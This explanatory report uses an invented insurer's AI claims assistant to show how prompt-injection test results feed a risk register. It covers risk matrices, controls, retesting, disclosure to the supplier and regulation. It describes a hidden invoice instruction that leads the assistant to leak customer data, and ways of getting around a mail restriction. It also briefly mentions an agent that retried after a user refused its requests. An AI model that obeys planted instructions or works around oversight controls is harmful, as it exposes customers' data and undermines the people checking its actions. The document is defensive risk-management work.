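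The report's sample register also shows that a status can mislead. In one entry, a natural disaster cuts communications lines. The response is to buy insurance for $125,000, and the status is "Closed". The insurance would pay for some of the disruption, but the lines could still fail. For the same reason, R-07 should stay open as long as the assistant can read and send email.

### R-07 at three dates

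In this invented example, the insurer writes one version of the entry after the workshop, another after the tests and a third after it restricts outgoing mail to customers' registered addresses.

| Field | After the workshop | After the tests | After the mail restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 14 January 2026 | 20 March 2026 | 27 April 2026 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Impact | 4 | 4 | 2 |
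| Score | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Expected yearly loss | No estimate | £85,000 (£22,000 to £424,000) | £5,300 (£1,400 to £27,000) |
| Evidence | Participants' opinions | 6 successes in 400 invoices; assumed two campaigns a year | Same tests; the mail service now rejects other addresses |
| Model version | None tested | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Owner | Claims director | Claims director | Claims director |
| Confidence | Low | Medium for the success rate, low for the number of campaigns | Low until a retest |
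| Treatment | None | Reduce: restrict outgoing mail | Accept the remaining risk, if the retest supports it |
| Status | Open | Open, reported to the risk committee | Open, awaiting retest |

The likelihood rises to 4 because the test results and the assumption about campaigns together imply about one successful attack a year. The mail restriction lowers the impact but not the likelihood, since the model hasn't changed. The ranges come from changing one input at a time, so they would be wider if several inputs were wrong at once.

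The first and last versions both score 8 but describe different situations. In January the entry covered a rare, expensive leak, though nobody had any evidence of how rare it was. In April it covered a leak that may happen every year but would cost about £5,000, a sixteenth of the January figure. Testing the assistant was the sensible response to the January entry, while accepting the risk may be the sensible response to the April one. A manager who saw only a chart of scores over time would conclude that R-07 had got worse for a month and then returned to normal.

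The scores also understate the size of the changes. At £80,000 a leak, the workshop's estimate of a 5% to 20% yearly chance implies an expected loss of £4,000 to £16,000 a year. The estimate after the tests was five to twenty-one times as high, but the score only doubled. The mail restriction then cut the expected loss to a sixteenth, but the score only halved.

### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

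R-07's scores come from a five-by-five risk matrix, a table that turns a likelihood rating and an impact rating into a priority. Cox (2008) made the best-known criticism of risk matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observing that national and international standards had encouraged many organisations to adopt them although little research had tested whether they improve decisions.

According to Talbot's (2018) summary, one of Cox's objections is that a matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Many pairs share a cell or a score, as the two versions of R-07 do. Others get different scores, but their ranges overlap so much that either risk could be larger.

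A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this risk inversion and illustrates it with an example from Cox about fuel leaks. It also happens in the insurer's register. R-15, the server takeover, has an expected loss of £12,000 and a 2% chance of happening each year. A likelihood rating of 2 starts at 5%, so R-15 gets a 1, and its score can't exceed 5 even with the highest impact rating. After the mail restriction, R-07 has an expected loss of only £5,300, but it scores 8 and so ranks above R-15.

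Risk matrices misrank risks most often when the frequent risks in a register tend to be mild and the rare ones severe. Suppose a matrix measures likelihood and impact from 0 to 1, and rates a risk "low" if both are below 0.5 and "medium" if only one is above 0.5. Suppose also that the likelihood and impact of every risk add up to 0.8. A low risk might then have a likelihood of 0.4 and an impact of 0.4, which multiply to 0.16. A medium risk might have a likelihood of 0.7 and an impact of 0.1, which multiply to 0.07. Every low risk in this register has a product above 0.15 and every medium risk has one below it, so ranking them at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

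Redrawing the matrix helps only partly. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's conditions for a matrix to agree with a numerical ranking. These conditions are restrictive because the lowest likelihood band starts at zero, so even its highest-impact cell includes events that almost never happen. Colouring that cell red would put some negligible risks at the top of the list, but leaving it green would mark the server takeover as a low risk.

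Talbot, a risk consultant, defends matrices as a way to keep a workshop on track and present complicated data at a glance. He agrees with most of what the critics have written, but objects that they judge a poorly defined matrix in isolation from the information people put into it. He compares this to a laboratory study of a drug's lethal dose, which doesn't reflect how people use the drug.

Better information would have helped in January, when the insurer's main error was a wrong guess about likelihood. But it doesn't answer the objection about order, because the insurer used the same estimates for the matrix and the expected losses, and the matrix still ranked R-07 and R-15 the wrong way round. Talbot's defence works better for communicating risks than for ranking them. A director can see from a score of 16 that R-07 needs attention, and may not want to read about confidence intervals first.

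Quinn and colleagues prefer numerical methods where possible. They show a matrix and then a loss exceedance curve, which gives the chance of losing at least a certain amount in a year. The invented organisation in their example has about a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more. For R-07 before the mail restriction, if campaigns arrive at random, the insurer has about a 65% chance of losing at least £80,000 in a year, a 29% chance of losing at least £160,000 and a 9% chance of losing at least £240,000. The insurer could easily record these three figures next to the 16, along with the assumed number of campaigns.

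Using decimals doesn't by itself fix the problems with a risk matrix. In the sample register by Quinn and colleagues, a ransomware attack has a likelihood of 0.9 and an impact of 0.9, which they multiply to get an exposure of 80%. That figure is still a score, written as a percentage, and not the probability of any event. A reader also can't tell how much money an impact of 0.9 represents.

### From one system to the whole company

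The claims assistant is one of many systems, and the board can't read a register for each. NIST describes three steps for combining them:

1. Aggregation puts all the entries in one place. Each gets an identifier that leads back to its original register, so entry 1 from System A becomes A-1.
2. Normalisation converts the entries to the same columns and scales. For example, if one unit ranks priorities as high, medium and low and another as 1, 2 and 3, somebody has to write down which matches which.
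3. Analysis merges duplicates, drops risks too small for the next level and looks for similar risks that different owners have treated differently.

If one department scored likelihood over a year and another over the life of a project, identical ratings mean different things, and normalisation can't correct this. Quinn and colleagues therefore recommend a consistent time frame from the start.

Merging entries also needs care. NIST gives the example of three entries about stolen documents, which a business unit could combine into one. The combined entry has to specify the kind of information, because losing medical records differs from losing marketing plans in both likelihood and impact. If two owners reduced a risk and a third accepted it, the combined register should show both responses. The difference may be reasonable, but someone should find out the reason.

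For the combined likelihood, NIST suggests taking the lowest value as the best case, the highest as the worst and the mean of the others as the most likely. This describes a typical system fairly well but can badly understate the risk to the company. If three assistants each have a 20% yearly chance of leaking data, NIST's method gives 20% for all three values, but the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, if the leaks are independent. They may not be independent if the assistants use the same rented model, because one update could weaken all three. Quinn and colleagues suggest a separate entry for two services failing at once, and the insurer could add one for a shared model.

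The company then merges the combined cybersecurity register with its registers for financial, legal and other risks to form an enterprise risk register. Senior managers choose the most important entries for a shorter enterprise risk profile and rank them by their effect on the company's objectives. R-07 might reach the board as part of an entry on customer data and AI assistants, and its identifier would let readers trace it back to the invoice tests.

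Which risks are escalated depends on risk appetite, the amount and type of risk that the most senior leaders will accept. Risk tolerance is a checkable limit based on that appetite. In an example from Quinn and colleagues, the appetite requires email to work during the large majority of the day, and the tolerance is no interruption longer than five minutes during core hours.

The insurer has a low appetite for leaks of customer data. Under a rule invented for this example, a system's managers must report a risk to the risk committee if it scores 12 or more, its expected yearly loss exceeds £50,000, or a single event could cost more than £500,000. In January, R-07 scored 8 and had no loss estimate, so it stayed in the claims department's register. In March, it met two of the conditions. The workshop's guess about likelihood had therefore lowered the risk's score and kept it from being reported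 to the committee.

The condition about single events is there for risks like R-15, the server takeover. This risk would never reach 12, and its expected loss is well below £50,000, but the committee should know about a possible loss of £600,000. NIST distinguishes a company's risk appetite from its risk capacity, the largest loss it could survive. Average losses are a poor guide to whether a company is near that limit, because it also has to survive bad years.

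### Who accepts the remaining risk

Testers report what they did and what happened, and they can recommend a control. The system owner, here the manager who runs the claims assistant, knows what a restriction would break and proposes a treatment. A person with authority over the business, who for R-07 is the claims director, then decides whether to pay for the treatment and whether to accept the remaining risk.

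Quinn and colleagues describe a similar division in US federal agencies, where a system owner may be responsible for a system's risks while a more senior authorising official is accountable for them. NIST suggests that the risk owner in a commercial company might be the general manager of a business unit. An entry that gives the owner only as "IT" doesn't identify anyone to ask about the risk. NIST recommends recording the person as well as the role, and checking regularly, for example every month, that the person is still the right one.

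The director first checks whether the risk is already within tolerance. If it isn't, the system owner can propose more controls or share the risk through insurance. If no affordable control is enough, NIST calls for a discussion with decision-makers, who may have limited room to adjust the tolerance. Their decision can also guide the owners of other systems that face the same problem.

A director who benefits from the assistant's savings has a reason to accept too much risk. The insurer can limit this by letting the claims director accept only risks below the three reporting thresholds and leaving the rest to the risk committee. Under this rule, the director could have ordered the mail restriction in March but couldn't have accepted R-07 as it was.

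The acceptance should be specific enough that someone can later tell whether it still applies. If the retest supports the new score, the director might accept "about one leak a year, to registered addresses only, with an expected yearly loss of £5,300, on model version 5.1, until 30 October 2026". A dated sentence like this, with a name beside it, would have shown Capita's regulator whether the company had accepted its administrator weakness.

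Quinn and colleagues want organisations to keep measuring risks after accepting them, preferably with indicators that give some warning. The insurer could count the emails the mail service blocks each month. A sudden rise might mean that a campaign has started or the model has become easier to manipulate.

### When each team keeps its own list

In many companies the security team tracks attacks, the data scientists track model errors and the compliance team tracks legal duties. R-07 could easily appear on all three teams' lists. Security might record it as "prompt injection, high". The data scientists might record that the model follows planted instructions 1.5% of the time and consider this a good result. Compliance might list a possible breach of data protection law and mark it as controlled because the company has a policy on customer data.

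The company could make a bad decision even if each description were accurate. The data scientists might replace the model to improve its summaries without knowing that the security team's result applied only to version 5.1. Compliance would have no reason to ask for a retest, since nothing on its own list had changed. When someone combined the lists for the board, the three entries might look like three risks, and the company could count one expected loss of £85,000 as £255,000. Or each team might assume that another was dealing with the risk.

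Capita is a documented example of part of this problem. On the day the attack began, its business units' separate lists did not match on the administrator weakness. The mismatch was between business units and involved no AI, so it doesn't show how often security, data science and compliance teams lose track of each other's work.

The teams need a common identifier and the same scales, but they needn't merge everything into one list. The IR 8286 series assumes separate registers for cybersecurity, privacy and supply-chain risks, which the company later combines. Data scientists also need to track many errors that would never concern a board. If each team marks its entry "R-07", anyone who plans to change the model can search for that identifier, find the security test and the legal duty, and ask the claims director before going ahead.

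## Fixing, retesting and keeping the register current

The insurer treated R-07 by restricting outgoing mail, but it had other options, none of which is a patch. They differ in whether they make a leak less likely or less harmful, and in how well they work against an attacker who knows about them.

| Repair | What it would mean for the claims assistant | What it mainly lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining by the supplier | A new model that follows hidden instructions less often | Likelihood |
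| Input and output filters | A program that rejects suspicious invoices and outgoing emails | Likelihood |
| Narrower permissions | Search covers only the current claim, and email goes only to registered addresses | Impact |
| Human approval | A clerk checks each email before it goes out | Likelihood |
| Separation of untrusted text from tools | The assistant fixes its plan before it reads the invoice | Likelihood |
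| Withdrawal of the feature | The assistant can no longer send email | Likelihood, to almost nothing by this route |

### Retraining and filters

Retraining helps, since some models in the public trials resisted injection much better than others. The insurer can benefit by moving to a better model, but it can't decide when the supplier will release one. Training on known attacks may also do little against new ones. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, including retrained models and filters, and broke most of them by adapting their attacks.

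Filters also struggle because a good injection can look like routine office text. One that got past a detector claimed that a new company policy required anyone who rescheduled a meeting to delete a tracking file. A filter strict enough to stop such a message would also block many genuine ones. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, who may well send most of the malicious invoices an insurer receives.

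*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared several defences on the same 13 tasks, using two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model faced 156 attacks per defence. Without any defence, 66% of the attacks on the smaller model and 86% of those on the larger one succeeded. A warning in the model's instructions reduced these rates to 65% and 55%. Marking untrusted text and adding a detector reduced them to 10% and 0%. But the attacks were fixed in advance, so the 0% is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who studies the detector.

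### Permissions, approval and separation

In the same experiment, a program outside the model checked every tool call before carrying it out. When it checked only whether the tool was on an approved list, 42% and 67% of attacks still succeeded. When it also tracked confidential data and checked that each call fitted the user's request, the rates fell to 1.3% and 7.7%, even though the models had tried to follow the attacker's instructions in 64% and 84% of the runs.

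All the remaining successful attacks came from one task. The agent had permission to write a status report, and the attacker got it to write a false one. The equivalent for R-07 is an email to the right claimant that contains somebody else's details, which no check on addresses can stop.

Results from two small models are weak evidence about the much better ones that companies now rent. But the checking program applies the same rules whichever model makes the request, so its results probably carry over better than a filter's. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's (2026) announcement of the new Top 10, Steve Wilson likewise recommends assuming that AI will sometimes be fooled and enforcing limits on what it can access and do.

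Human approval works only if the clerks keep reading carefully. If a clerk catches 90% of malicious emails and an attacker gets ten of them to the approval screen, the chance that at least one goes out is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who grew tired as requests accumulated. Without the checking program, an attacker in full control of the model got a severe action past the reviewer in every run. A rule that automatically refused everything after the first approval request in a task cut this to 17% of runs. They assumed the reviewer's behaviour, so the simulation can't show how often real clerks would fail.

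Studies of real users raise concerns about relying on user approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 cases, the user had allowed actions without being asked each time, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than growing trust. It also quotes a software practitioner whose agent tried another approach after they refused several requests.

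The design of the permission request matters too. Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite earlier research showing that people who see a request don't necessarily understand it. A bare "Allow this action?" leaves users essentially guessing, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The insurer's clerks should at least see the recipient, the claim number and a warning if the email mentions another customer.

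Separation means that the assistant decides which tools to use before it reads untrusted text. CaMeL, a research system, plans from the user's request alone. Text it reads later can supply a value, such as the amount on an invoice, but can't add a step. Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of agent tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. However, *ToolFence* (2026) points out that a similar system, IPIGuard, doesn't reliably check the details of a call it has already permitted, such as an email's recipient. IPIGuard's limits on new actions can also interfere with legitimate work.

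A more basic difficulty is that CaMeL relies on a request from a trusted user, while the claims assistant's requests arrive by email from strangers. The insurer would have to write the plans itself, for example "register the claim, ask for any missing document and reply to the claimant". These plans would probably work for routine claims and fail for unusual ones, which clerks would have to handle.

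Withdrawing the feature needs the least evidence, because an assistant without an email tool can't leak anything by email. The testers would still have to look for other ways to leak data, such as the reference text on a payment. The insurer would lose whatever time the feature saves, so withdrawal makes most sense for a feature that saves little, or as a stopgap while engineers build a better fix.

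### How often companies repair AI findings

Companies fix only 38% of high-risk findings in language-model applications, according to a widely quoted figure from Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026*. The report analyses more than 16,500 penetration tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. These tests cover all types of system, so the 38% comes from a smaller number of AI tests.

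Cobalt, the security company that ran the tests, sells this kind of testing, and its press release, *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, recommends continuous penetration testing as the remedy. Cobalt therefore benefits if readers find the results alarming, although it gave the data to Cyentia for independent analysis.

The report gives two figures for software in general, 86% and 52%. In Cobalt's *The State of Pentesting Report*, Wade Baker, one of Cyentia's founders, explains the difference. The 86% is the share of high-risk findings that the median organisation fixes. When Baker pooled the high-risk findings from all organisations, the share was about half, because organisations with long lists of findings tend to fix a smaller proportion. The 38% also appears to be a pooled figure, so about 50% is a fairer comparison than 86%.

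The gap looked much larger a year earlier, when Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) put the repair rate at 21% for serious AI findings and 69% for serious findings overall. But that edition used ten years of tests instead of five, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the data changed.

Testers also rated 32% of AI findings high-risk, compared with 12% of all findings. About 20% of AI findings are therefore both high-risk and unfixed (0.32 × 0.62), compared with about 6% of all findings (0.12 × 0.5).

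When companies do repair AI findings, they don't seem unusually slow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* reports that the mean time to resolve an AI finding rose from 19 to 36 days in a year. The median organisation takes 39 days to resolve high-risk findings of all types, according to Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report*. A mean and a median aren't strictly comparable, but the main difference seems to be how many AI findings companies haven't repaired. Some of those may be new. Few companies tested language models five years ago, and a finding from last month counts as open even if engineers are already working on it.

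### Why so many findings stay open

Prompt injection has no patch, but that only partly explains why many of the flaws found in testing go unrepaired. The repair rate rose from 21% to 38% in a year, even though nobody invented a patch in that time. Tests of AI applications also find many ordinary software flaws that companies know how to fix.

Gunter Ollman, Cobalt's chief technology officer, mostly blames flaws inside the models, which customers often can't fix themselves. This fits the hidden invoice instruction, since only the supplier can retrain the model. But he also advises customers to limit the risk by blocking the model's access to data, which they can do without waiting for the supplier.

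Whether such a block counts as a repair depends on how the testers worded the finding. The insurer's mail restriction closes F-03, "email goes to any address without approval", but not F-01, "hidden instruction in an invoice works", because the model still follows the hidden instruction. Counting these two findings gives a repair rate of 50%, although the expected loss for R-07 has fallen to a sixteenth of what it was. Some of the open findings in Cobalt's data may be equally harmless by now, so a low repair rate can overstate the remaining danger.

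Other findings may stay open because nobody is assigned to fix them. In CSO Online's *Pen tests show AI security flaws far more severe than legacy software* (2026), Benny Lakunishok of the security firm Zero Networks says that responsibility is often split among engineering, security, legal, procurement and business teams. Adrian Furtuna of Pentest-Tools.com adds that developers have an established way to fix SQL injection but often none for prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* (2026) mentions a shortage of people who understand both security and AI, and projects too new to have settled procedures.

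These are opinions, mostly from people who sell security products. Still, unclear ownership and inexperience probably explain more of the gap than the lack of a patch does. They would affect every type of AI finding, including those with a known fix, and both could improve within a year. A company can do something about them by giving each risk an owner.

### Retesting in two steps

Testers should first rerun the old attacks and then try new ones designed to get around the fix. In an invented retest of the mail restriction, the insurer's testers began with the same 400 invoices. The model tried 7 times to email the fictitious customer's record to the testers' mailbox, and the mail service rejected every email. The testers recorded these attempts as partial successes, so the register shows that the restriction stopped the leak but the model was as easy to fool as before.

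A real attacker who learns of the restriction will stop using outside addresses. The testers therefore need to know exactly how the repair works, and Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human red teamers these details. They might then add a second recipient after a registered one, use an address that closely resembles a registered one, or ask the assistant to change a customer's registered address first.

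The experiment by Aljumaily and colleagues shows why rerunning the old attacks isn't enough. They built a simple and a more careful version of a program that checks the details of each tool call. Against fixed attacks on the larger model, the two performed almost identically, with 21% and 22% succeeding. But out of 33 variants designed to get around such checks, the simple version would have let through 18 and the careful one only 6. An insurer that reran only its old invoices could easily approve a mail restriction that an attacker could get around by adding a second recipient.

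For the second step, the insurer's testers made 200 new attempts over two days. None got data to an outside address, but 3 made the assistant send the fictitious customer's details to another claimant's registered address, which a tester controlled. This is a success rate of 1.5%, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 4.3%. The result supports the April estimate of about one leak a year, with data going only to registered addresses. The testers also recorded that each email contained only one customer's details, as assumed in the £5,000 loss estimate.

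The record of both steps should include the number of attempts. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, successful attacks on each model increased roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. A team that works twice as long will therefore tend to find about twice as many successful attacks, even if the system hasn't changed.

Testers should send ordinary emails too, because restricting the assistant to customers' registered addresses also stops it from writing to repair shops. An engineer might fix that by allowing a list of outside addresses, and each one gives the attacker another address to try.

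Ordinary software repairs need the same care. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 to patch six serious flaws. Both models had a low success rate. Their patches often closed only some of the routes to a flaw, or added checks that passed the tests without removing the cause. The insurer should therefore test its updated attachment program with several malicious files, not just the one in the original report.

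### Events that reopen an entry

After the retest, the claims director accepted the remaining risk on model version 5.1 until 30 October 2026, but the insurer should review it sooner if something changes. ITPro's *I bought the tool to save time* describes a survey in which almost half of security practitioners said they test AI systems only when a stakeholder specifically asks. If the insurer had a list of events that automatically reopen an entry, no one would have to ask.

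| Event | Why R-07 may be out of date | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The success rate applies only to version 5.1 | Repeat both steps of the retest |
| New tool or data source | It may expose more data or offer another way to send it out | Update the diagram and test the new route |
| Changed system prompt (the model's standing instructions) | New wording can change how often the model obeys a planted instruction | Rerun the old invoices, and adapt them if the results differ |
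| Published attack | The testers may never have tried it | Try it on a copy of the assistant |
| Incident, at the insurer or at a company with a similar system | Attacks may be more frequent or more expensive than assumed | Revise the estimates and test the route |
| Expired acceptance | Nobody has agreed to bear the risk any longer | Ask the director to decide again |

A published attack is often the most urgent. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports data from VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws. In the first half of 2026, half of the flaws with a confirmed exploit were first exploited within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 days a year earlier. About 23% were exploited on or before the day of disclosure. If the insurer reviewed its register only once a quarter, an attack published just after one review might be in use before the next. These data cover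 catalogued software flaws. Criminals may need less time to copy an injection because it is only text.

The insurer can automate some of the checks. A program can compare the model's version with the one in the register each day, and a change request form can include a field for the identifiers of any affected risks. A new edition of OWASP's Top 10 needs less work, since someone only has to read it and check for risks missing from the register.

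Reopening an entry doesn't always mean reassessing it from scratch. The mail service rejects outside addresses whichever model is running, so a new model version shouldn't undo that restriction. The new version could still change how often the model sends one claimant's details to another, which now makes up most of the risk.

### Revising the likelihood between tests

The insurer can improve its original estimate of two campaigns a year without running any tests, by combining it with a count of campaigns as they arrive.

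A simple way to do this is to treat the original estimate as if it were past data. Suppose the insurer gives its estimate the same weight as one year of observation in which it saw two campaigns. If it then sees *n* campaigns in *t* years, its new estimate is:

campaigns per year = (2 + *n*) / (1 + *t*)

This formula follows from Bayes' rule if campaigns arrive at random and the insurer describes its initial uncertainty about their rate with a gamma distribution, a standard choice for rates. If the insurer sees three campaigns in the first three months (an invented figure), the estimate rises to 5/1.25 = 4 a year, and the expected loss for R-07 doubles from £5,300 to about £10,600. If it sees none, the estimate falls only to 1.6 a year and the expected loss to about £4,200, because three months without a campaign are weak evidence of a lower rate.

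The insurer will probably miss some campaigns. If it detects a share *d* of them, it should replace *t* with *dt*. If it detects half, three months with no detected campaigns would lower the estimate only to about 1.8 a year. The weight given to the original estimate is also a judgement, so the insurer should record it in the register with the result.

At four campaigns a year, the insurer should expect about two leaks a year, but the claims director had accepted only about one. The expected loss would still be far below the £50,000 threshold for reporting to the risk committee, so the director could accept the new figure or pay for another control.

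Monitoring can also provide evidence about the success rate. Suppose the three campaigns contained 120 emails and the assistant obeyed 5 of them, as shown by the rejected messages in the mail log and the emails it did send. That rate, 4.2%, would be above the 3.2% upper limit from the original tests. But with so few emails, the 95% interval runs from about 1.8% to 9.4% and overlaps the interval from those tests. The attackers may be better than the testers, or the higher rate may be due to chance. The insurer should add the attackers' emails to its test set and retest before changing the rate.

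Incidents elsewhere are harder to convert into a number. A leak at another insurer with a similar assistant would be a good reason to test the same route and perhaps to assume more campaigns. General statistics are less useful. CSO Online says that prompt-injection reports on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay researchers for finding flaws, rose by 540% in a year. Those reports count flaws that researchers found, not attacks, so the insurer shouldn't multiply its two campaigns by six. According to VulnCheck's data, attackers had exploited only 14 of the 1,061 flaws that people found with the help of AI in the first half of 2026.

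### Reporting a flaw to the supplier

The insurer can't retrain its model, but it can give the supplier the evidence needed to do so. It should first check whether the fault is in the model. The testers can give the same model version a short, neutral set of instructions, a dummy email tool and the invoice that worked in the attack. If the model still tries to send the record, the supplier has something to investigate. If it doesn't, the cause is probably in the insurer's own instructions or software.

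The insurer then sends the supplier's security contact the exact text, the model version and settings, the tools available, the harm, and the number of attempts and successes. These numbers matter because the supplier will try to reproduce the attack. If the attack works 1.5% of the time and the supplier tries it 20 times, there is a 74% chance that it will see no successes, and it might dismiss the report. The insurer should therefore send the version of the invoice that worked most often, with that version's success rate. It should remove all real customer data before sending anything.

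Many software companies run a disclosure programme, which gives outsiders a way to report flaws, or a bug bounty, which also pays for reports. The rules vary and change, so the insurer should read the current ones before testing the supplier's service or expecting a reward. A report is most likely to qualify if it shows a repeatable way to reach someone else's data through the supplier's own product. EchoLeak was such a flaw, and Microsoft fixed it after a private report.

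Microsoft's severity classification would give a lower rating to a jailbreak that affects only the person who typed it. Programmes designed for software flaws may exclude jailbreaks or direct them to a separate channel for model behaviour. The customer would normally be responsible for permissions it chose, such as the claims assistant's unrestricted email. R-07 falls between these cases, because the supplier's model obeys the instruction but the insurer's permissions caused most of the harm. The insurer should report the model's behaviour without counting on the supplier to treat it as a vulnerability.

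Dziemian and colleagues disclosed their attacks carefully. They gave each AI company the attacks on its own models and on open models, and gave the full collection to government AI institutes in the UK and the US. They published only 95 attacks, which all worked on the open model Qwen but on none of the closed models. The insurer should also keep a working invoice private while the supplier investigates, and agree on a date before publishing any details.

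The insurer adds the date of its report and the supplier's reference number to F-01 in the register, and leaves the finding open. If the supplier says a new version fixes the problem, the insurer should run both steps of the retest on that version before changing the likelihood of R-07.

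## What laws and standards require

The insurer links its tests to its register because the link helps it make decisions, but some laws and standards also require parts of this work. They differ in whether they require a risk analysis, security tests or a documented link between the two. Most either apply only to certain developers or are not legally binding.

### The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

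The EU AI Act places most of its duties on providers of high-risk systems. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring and credit assessment. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires a documented risk management system. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. It must also consider data collected after release. The residual risk must be judged acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

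Article 9 also links the analysis to testing by requiring providers to test "for the purpose of identifying the most appropriate and targeted risk management measures". They must test before release, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance, so they can't decide after a bad result that it was good enough.

The article lets the provider choose the threshold, and whether a system passes can depend on whether that threshold applies to single attempts or to whole campaigns. Suppose the insurer required the invoice attack to succeed in fewer than 5% of attempts. The original claims assistant would pass, because the attack succeeds against it in 1.5% of attempts. If the insurer applied the same 5% to campaigns, the assistant would fail, because a campaign of 50 attempts would succeed 53% of the time.

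The European Commission's *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". A system must resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. The general rule probably also covers prompt injection, which the article doesn't mention, because an instruction hidden in an invoice is an outsider's attempt to alter the assistant's output.

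The duty to test comes from Article 9, not Article 15. The tests required by Article 9 must ensure that the system meets all the requirements in that section of the Act, including those in Article 15. The provider also needs the risk analysis to decide how much protection is enough, because the measures must be appropriate to the risks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and in the ones for general-purpose models. One difficulty is that a provider can't tell from the word "appropriate" whether 1.5% is good enough.

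A provider couldn't hand over a register like the insurer's unchanged, because Article 9 is about harm to people and R-07's expected loss is mostly the cost to the company. R-07 would need a second impact rating for harm to the customers whose data leaked. The Act's technical documentation has to include test reports and a description of the risk management system, but it doesn't have to include a table that links each finding to a risk, so a provider could file both documents without anyone being able to trace a result from one to the other.

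These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, lists 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in Annex I products.

Even then, the claims assistant would probably fall outside the rules. The insurance uses listed in Annex III are risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, and the assistant handles claims with repair invoices. If the insurer sold health policies in the EU and let the assistant help set premiums, it would need to check again whether the rules apply.

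### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The company that supplies the insurer's model may have duties under Article 55, which has applied since 2 August 2025. The article covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models so capable or widely used that they could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

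artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires these providers to evaluate their models, to run and document adversarial tests that look for systemic risks and ways to reduce them, and to assess and mitigate those risks. The required tests therefore serve the risk analysis. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists two further duties: to monitor, report and address serious incidents, and to provide adequate cybersecurity.

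The supplier's duties help the insurer only indirectly. A leak of one insurer's customer files is not a systemic risk, so a supplier could meet its duties without testing an agent that reads invoices. The supplier's compliance also does not show that the insurer has set sensible permissions.

### NIST's voluntary frameworks

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for voluntary use. Under its four functions, organisations set policies and responsibilities (Govern), describe the system and its risks (Map), assess those risks (Measure) and decide what to do about them (Manage). Under Measure, they should evaluate and document security and resilience, using the concerns they identified under Map. Under Manage, they should prioritise documented risks by impact, likelihood and available resources. The framework therefore recommends testing for listed risks and using the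 results to manage them, but only in outline.

NIST is revising its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A company that uses the revised version as its only checklist could overlook misinformation, which rose two places in OWASP's latest list.

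The Cyber AI Profile covers security findings in more detail. Megas and colleagues take the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and add notes on securing AI systems, using AI for defence and stopping attackers who use AI. The table shows the outcomes closest to the insurer's work, with the draft's notes and priorities (1 is highest) for securing AI systems.

| Outcome | What an organisation should achieve | Note on AI | Priority |
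|---|---|---|---|
| ID.RA-01 | "Vulnerabilities in assets are identified, validated, and recorded" | AI brings "a new suite of vulnerabilities to be identified, tracked, and recorded" | 1 |
| ID.RA-04 | "Potential impacts and likelihoods of threats exploiting vulnerabilities are identified and recorded" | New attack routes include data leakage and poisoning | 1 |
| ID.RA-05 | Use these records to understand inherent risk and prioritise responses | "Standard cybersecurity practices apply" | 3 |
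| ID.RA-06 | Choose, plan and track the responses | "Standard cybersecurity practices apply" | 3 |
| ID.RA-07 | Assess and record changes and exceptions | The effects of a change may be impossible to predict without testing | 2 |
| ID.IM-02 | Find improvements through security tests | Use AI red teaming and test with suppliers | 3 |

The draft gives top priority to recording vulnerabilities and likelihoods, and the lowest priority, level 3, to using them. NIST calls level 3 "foundational" and warns against reading it as unimportant. But the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" is least helpful where findings are supposed to affect decisions. The insurer, for example, could not use standard severity scores to convert its attack success rate into a yearly likelihood.

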